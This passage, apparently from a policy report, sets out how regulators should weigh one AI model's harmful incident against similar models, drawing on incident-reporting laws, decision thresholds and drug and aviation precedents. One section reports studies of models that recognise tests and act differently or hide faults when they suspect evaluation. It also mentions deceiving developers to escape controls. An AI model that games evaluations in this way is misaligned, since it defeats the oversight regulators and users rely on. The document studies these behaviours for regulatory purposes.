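| EU Code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, in some cases, national authorities |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police |
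| RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | New York State |

SB 53 has no equivalent of Measure 7.6, so a developer doesn't have to reassess its model when a similar one causes harm. The developer may never even see the other company's report. California can share reports with other parts of government, but the reports are exempt from its public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized summary each year. D's developer might learn from the summary, many months after the event, that some model had failed, without learning which one or enough about the cause to test for it. However, companies may report more candidly if their rivals can't read the reports.

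The law also sets a high threshold for reporting. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Many of the 2026 break-ins would probably not qualify.

A model's relationship to other models can affect whether these laws cover it. SB 53 counts the computing power used for a model's original training together with that used for later changes, so a developer can't avoid the law by presenting a lightly retrained model as a small new one. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models distilled from a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to SB 53.

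None of the three major AI proposals before Congress is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice the same fault in two developers' models. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, which would give them a financial reason to learn from each other's incidents. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so its regulator would have to decide each time which earlier models' failures should count against the new one.

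## Choosing a response to match the evidence

Whichever law applies, someone has to decide how far A's deletion of the customer records should count against B, C and D. The evidence from drugs and from the 2026 break-ins supports an argument in four steps:

1. When A causes harm, the same fault becomes more likely in models that share the probable cause.
2. Cheap measures make sense even when the fault is fairly unlikely, while costly ones make sense only when it is likely.
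3. Testing a model directly can change how likely the fault is.
4. The regulator should therefore notify the other developers and have their models tested, then restrict a model only if the result calls for it.

Each step faces a serious objection, and the conclusion fails when the harm is grave enough.

### When a test is worth its cost

In the earlier example of a shared cause, model B had a 33.5% chance of having A's fault. Suppose the fault would do 50 units of harm, where a unit might be a million dollars. Reviewing B costs 1 unit. Restricting B costs 20 but prevents the harm. If the regulator does nothing, the expected harm is 0.335 × 50, or about 16.8. That is less than 20, so a restriction isn't worth its cost unless the probability rises above 20 ÷ 50, or 40%.

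The review includes a test that catches 80% of models with the fault and correctly clears 90% of those without it. B has a 33.45% chance of failing this test (0.335 × 0.8 + 0.665 × 0.1). If it fails, the probability that it has the fault rises to about 80%, and the regulator should restrict it. If it passes, the probability falls to about 10%, and the regulator should leave it alone. The expected cost of testing first is:

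1 + (0.3345 × 20) + (0.067 × 50) ≈ 11.0

The last term covers the harm if B is faulty but passes the test, which has a probability of 0.335 × 0.2, or 0.067. The expected loss from testing first is therefore about 6 units lower than from doing nothing and 9 units lower than from restricting B at once.

The test is worth running only because its result can change the decision. Doctors use the same reasoning when they are unsure of a diagnosis. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds introduced by Pauker and Kassirer. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the upper one. For an AI model with probability p of having the fault, the expected loss is 50p from doing nothing, 20 from restricting the model, and 3 + 24p from testing first. Testing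 first has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 12% and 71%.

With these thresholds, the regulator needs to know only which range the probability falls in. This helps because the 33.5% in the first step comes from guesses about why A failed, and early guesses are often wrong. Anthropic revised its own explanation of the break-ins within about six weeks. The earlier table of causes gave 34% for B, 48% for C and 15% for D, and testing is the best choice for all three. C's probability rose to 71% once the retailer's logs showed that the confirmation step was on. That is almost exactly at the upper threshold, where testing first and restricting at once are about equally good.

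A different objection to the second step is that inexpensive measures become expensive when a regulator applies them to every model. Suppose the regulator tests 1,000 models, of which 20 have the fault. Most of the failures would be false alarms, and a model that failed would have only a 14% chance of having the fault, well below the 40% needed for a restriction. The regulator would therefore spend 1,000 units without changing any decision. A notice costs far less than a test, and it lets developers who know that their models share the cause identify themselves.

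The calculation also gives a loss to B's developer the same weight as harm to bystanders. A regulator that thinks harm to bystanders should count double can raise the 50 to 100. Restricting B at once would then be better than doing nothing, but testing first would still be better than either.

### When the harm is severe or irreversible

*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy. The table shows how the best response to B changes with the size of the harm, if all else stays the same.

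| Harm if B has the fault | Cost of doing nothing | Cost of restricting at once | Cost of testing first | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 | 20 | 9.0 | Do nothing |
| 50 | 16.8 | 20 | 11.0 | Test first |
| 150 | 50.3 | 20 | 17.7 | Test first |
| 500 | 167.5 | 20 | 41.2 | Restrict at once |

Testing first is best when the harm is between about 29 and 184 units. Above 184, even a good result would not be reassuring enough to leave B unrestricted. If the harm is 500, B's expected harm after passing the test is still about 50, which is more than the loss from restricting it. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* likewise advises doctors to start treatment without the test if a negative result would still leave the disease likely enough to treat.

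The regulator could lift the restriction on B if the model also passed a second test that was unlikely to miss the fault for the same reason as the first. The probability that B has the fault would then fall to about 2%.

A temporary restriction is often a good compromise. Suppose the figures cover a year and the test takes a month. With a harm of 500, leaving B on the market for that month leads to about 14 units of expected harm, while restricting it leads to a loss of less than 2. With a harm of 50, the expected harm for the month is 1.4, so B can stay on sale while the test runs.

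The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the best argument against starting with a mild response. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after a faulty sensor caused a system called MCAS to push its nose down repeatedly. Eight days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. In December FAA analysts estimated that, unless MCAS was fixed, the fleet could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its lifetime, even with the directive in place. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing everyone on board. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019).

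The decision rule would not have supported the FAA's choice. Every 737 MAX had the same software, so there was little doubt that the others shared the fault, and the harm was hundreds of deaths. The FAA was wrong to rely on a reminder without good evidence that it would work. Its estimate assumed that 99 in 100 pilots would respond correctly, but in a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react, long enough to lose the aircraft. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this. An AI regulator should likewise not assume that a notice prevents harm until it knows what developers have done in response.

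### Models that recognize a test

The calculations so far assume that B behaves the same way in tests as in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

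A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when no one asks. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements from inside one model that suggest it often does so unprompted. The measurements showed signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a well-known programming benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

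Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models on hazardous tasks including robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes overall. One model reasoned that the test might call for a refusal, then took the dangerous action anyway. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to remark that it was in a test. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave.

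Suppose B hides its fault in half of the cases where the test would otherwise have caught it. The test's sensitivity then falls from 80% to 40%, and a pass lowers the probability that B has the fault only from 33.5% to 25%. If the harm is 50 units, testing is still slightly better than doing nothing. But restricting B at once becomes the best choice when the harm exceeds about 75 units, compared with 184 at 80% sensitivity. A regulator with less reliable tests should therefore restrict a dangerous model at a lower level of harm, without waiting for test results.

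Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it treats a simulation as having no real consequences, so a failure in an obviously fake office is weaker evidence than one in a realistic setting.

Testers can reduce both problems if they have enough access. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. For a closed model, this requires the developer's cooperation. The paper also reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test. Reviewing records of real use avoids the problem of test recognition, since the model was not being tested, but it can find only faults that have already appeared.

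### Limits of the drug comparison

Drug regulators had good reason to act on a shared mechanism before testing each drug. The trial that exposed tofacitinib's risks followed patients for a median of four years, and nobody could have repeated it for two other drugs in a few weeks. By contrast, a tester can run C on fake customer records thousands of times without endangering anyone. Drug regulators have comparable tests for only a few harms, such as heart-rhythm problems, which laboratory tests can help predict. An AI regulator therefore has less excuse for leaving a whole class of models under suspicion instead of testing each one.

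Developers can also fix a model, whereas a drug company that changes a molecule has made a different drug. OpenAI replaced the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. The possibility of a fix makes a short restriction more attractive, because it may last only until the developer has retrained the model or added a safeguard.

The FDA could correct its warning on estrogen using 20 years of follow-up data, but an AI model may be off the market before anyone has a year of data on it. A regulator that waits for the kind of long-term data drug regulators rely on will usually be judging a model that few people still use.

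The comparison with drugs is still close for harms that develop slowly in people. If a companion chatbot makes lonely teenagers more isolated over several months, no overnight test will reveal it, and a realistic experiment could hurt the participants. The regulator would need to compare rates of harm among users of different chatbots, and might have to act on a suspected shared cause before it had the results.

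### The aviation rule

US aviation law has a rule for deciding when a fault in one aircraft justifies action on others. Under section 39.5 of the federal aviation regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues a binding directive when it finds that one product has an unsafe condition and that others "of the same type design" probably have it too or will develop it. A directive can require inspections, repairs or limits on use. Under a draft revision of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual*, staff would use other means to address a problem confined to one aircraft.

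The rule suits an industry in which thousands of aircraft share an approved design. The nearest AI equivalent of a type design is a model version, whose copies are even more alike than two aircraft of the same design. But applied literally, the rule would cover other copies of A and not B or D. It would cover C only if regulators treated a shared base model as a shared design.

The FAA handled a similar gap by responding more mildly to a model outside the type. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day, and airlines grounded more than 170 of these jets, according to Michigan Public's *The FAA says airlines should check the door plugs on another model* (2024). An older model, the 737-900ER, had an identical door plug, and some airlines that checked theirs had found problems with the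 bolts. For that model, the FAA's *Boeing 737-900ER Mid-Cabin Door Plug Inspection* (2024) recommended an inspection but did not require one.

The FAA took the strongest action on the model where the fault had appeared and asked for an inexpensive check on aircraft with the same suspect part. It did not ground every Boeing aircraft just because they had the same maker. The numbers support a similar approach for AI.

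The FAA's manual also distinguishes a faulty part from a faulty installation. If a part is dangerous in itself, the directive applies to the part on any aircraft. If the danger comes from how the part is installed on a particular aircraft, the directive applies to that aircraft. An AI regulator could make the same distinction. If A's fault lies in the base model, every product built on that base needs checking. If it comes from the retailer's missing confirmation step, the regulator should look at how businesses set up their agents.

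### Fairness, disclosure and trade secrets

D's developer may object that it is paying for a competitor's mistake. In the worked example, it pays 1 unit for a test and faces a restriction only if D fails. This is much less of a burden than a class-wide restriction, but it could still matter to a small company. Requiring A's developer to share the test that reproduces the fault would keep the cost down.

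The threat of regulation could also make developers less willing to report problems. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) argues that companies already avoid keeping detailed records of harm because people who sue them can obtain those records. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's legal liability. That might make one company's products safer, but other developers would learn nothing from the incidents.

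Aviation reduces the fear of punishment by separating learning from enforcement. Pilots and other staff can report problems to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to punish people. Wei and Heim note that NASA's reporting system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975, but that only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined a similar one. AI developers compete fiercely and might be just as reluctant to join, so a voluntary system can't replace a legal duty to report serious harm.

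*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends combining compulsory and voluntary reporting. Reports would be compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events, because a broad or vague duty could flood the regulator with poor reports. Companies and users could report lesser harms voluntarily. A developer should not be penalized for reporting a near miss, but the regulator must remain free to restrict a model that fails a test.

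Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than they seem, because D's developer needs to know what task A was doing, which tools it had and what it did wrong, but doesn't need A's weights or training data. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that details of how a company builds its models should go only to governments, while information about risks, harms and remedies should also go to other developers and independent experts. They acknowledge that the two kinds of information overlap, since a training method can be both a safety measure and a commercial advantage.

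They would also share reports only with developers that contribute their own. This rewards participation, but it could exclude C's maker, a small company that may have little to report, even though C is quite likely to have the fault. Warnings about a serious fault should go to every developer whose models might have it.

Some companies will try to stay outside whatever class the regulator defines. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers exploited unclear US rules by denying that defects existed or that they affected safety. Some state laws exempted thefts of encrypted data from reporting, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also stolen the key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. If an AI regulator asks whether a model is similar to A, the company can choose the answer that suits it. The regulator can make evasion harder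 by asking factual questions that an inspector can check, such as whether the company trained the model with a particular reward.

### What an incident report should record

None of this works if the report on A contains only the name of a product and a description of the damage. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the person reached it and where the problem occurred. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open-ended answer.

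Judging other models takes more information than fixing A does. A useful report would record at least the following.

| What to record | Why it matters for other models |
|---|---|
| Exact version, settings and active safeguards | Identifies copies, and products with the same weights but different safeguards |
| Base model, teacher models and important training data | Identifies models that may have inherited the fault |
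| Rewards and practice tasks that may have contributed | Identifies the developer's other models, and rivals that used the same methods |
| Task, tools, permissions and any contractor | Shows whether the situation could recur with a different model |
| Number of similar tasks completed without harm | Allows the regulator to compare rates |
| Steps that reproduce the failure | Gives other developers a test |
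| Suspected cause, and how certain it is | Gives a first estimate of the chance that others share it |

A company can't supply all of this within a few days, so the suspected cause could follow later, as the EU Code already allows.

The report then has to reach the right people. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Someone who finds a problem in several models may have to fill in a different form for each company. The researchers' system, FLARE-AI, has six required questions and can send one report to many developers and incident databases. It is voluntary and does not format reports for particular regulators. The researchers also warn that attackers could exploit details of unfixed flaws, so a report on a hacking method should go to fewer people than one on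 careless deletion.

Someone independent should also check the suspected cause, because A's developer and the retailer each have an interest in blaming the other. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends an agency to investigate significant AI incidents, much as safety boards investigate transport accidents. CSET would combine these investigations with compulsory reporting, voluntary reporting and reports from the public, since each kind of reporting misses incidents that the others catch.

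### Who should have to prove what

The more a measure costs, the more evidence the regulator should need. To send a notice, it should need only a plausible shared cause. To require a test, it should have to name the cause it suspects and explain why the model may share it. To restrict a model, it should have to show that the probability of the fault, multiplied by the harm, exceeds the cost of the restriction. For B, the probability would have to be more than 40%, which a failed test could establish.

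Developers hold most of the evidence, however, so they should have to produce it. US aviation divides the work in a similar way. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the FAA decides whether an unsafe condition exists, while the company holding the design approval must report defects and develop the correction. An AI developer should not benefit from refusing to reveal whether it used a suspect reward, so the regulator could assume that it did and calculate the probability accordingly.

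Once a model has failed a sound test, its developer should have to show that the test was wrong or that the fault has been fixed. A manufacturer's assurance that every aircraft already complies doesn't stop the FAA from issuing a directive. But anyone can propose another way to deal with the danger, which the FAA can approve if it is safe enough. Under a similar rule, C's maker might keep its model on sale without retraining it, by adding a confirmation step that the model can't bypass.

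It is fairer to require developers to meet a stated pass mark on a stated test than to make them prove that a fault is completely absent, which no number of clean runs could do. Many AI developers could complete such a test within 30 days, the time drug companies have to object to a class warning.

### When a measure should lapse

Several drug warnings lasted for a decade or more because nobody had to justify keeping them. A measure that rests only on B's resemblance to A should therefore expire after a set period, perhaps 90 days. The regulator could renew it, but only with new evidence, such as a failed test or a better account of the cause. That period should pause while a developer owes the regulator records or test results, because some companies would otherwise withhold them until the measure expired.

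A measure based on a fault found in B itself is different, because the fault doesn't disappear after 90 days. The FAA sometimes orders a temporary measure, such as repeated inspections, and later orders a repair that makes it unnecessary. Similarly, a restriction on B could end when a new version passes the test that the old one failed, modified so that the developer can't train the model just to pass it.

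The restriction should follow the weights, whatever name the developer sells them under. A new product with B's weights would carry the same restriction, while a model the developer trained from scratch would get a new estimate. The FAA keeps a directive in force even when every owner has complied, because the unsafe design remains approved and someone could undo the repair. A developer could likewise put old weights back into service, and people may keep running copies of a published model for years. The record of the fault and the test that reveals it should stay available for as long as anyone can run those weights.
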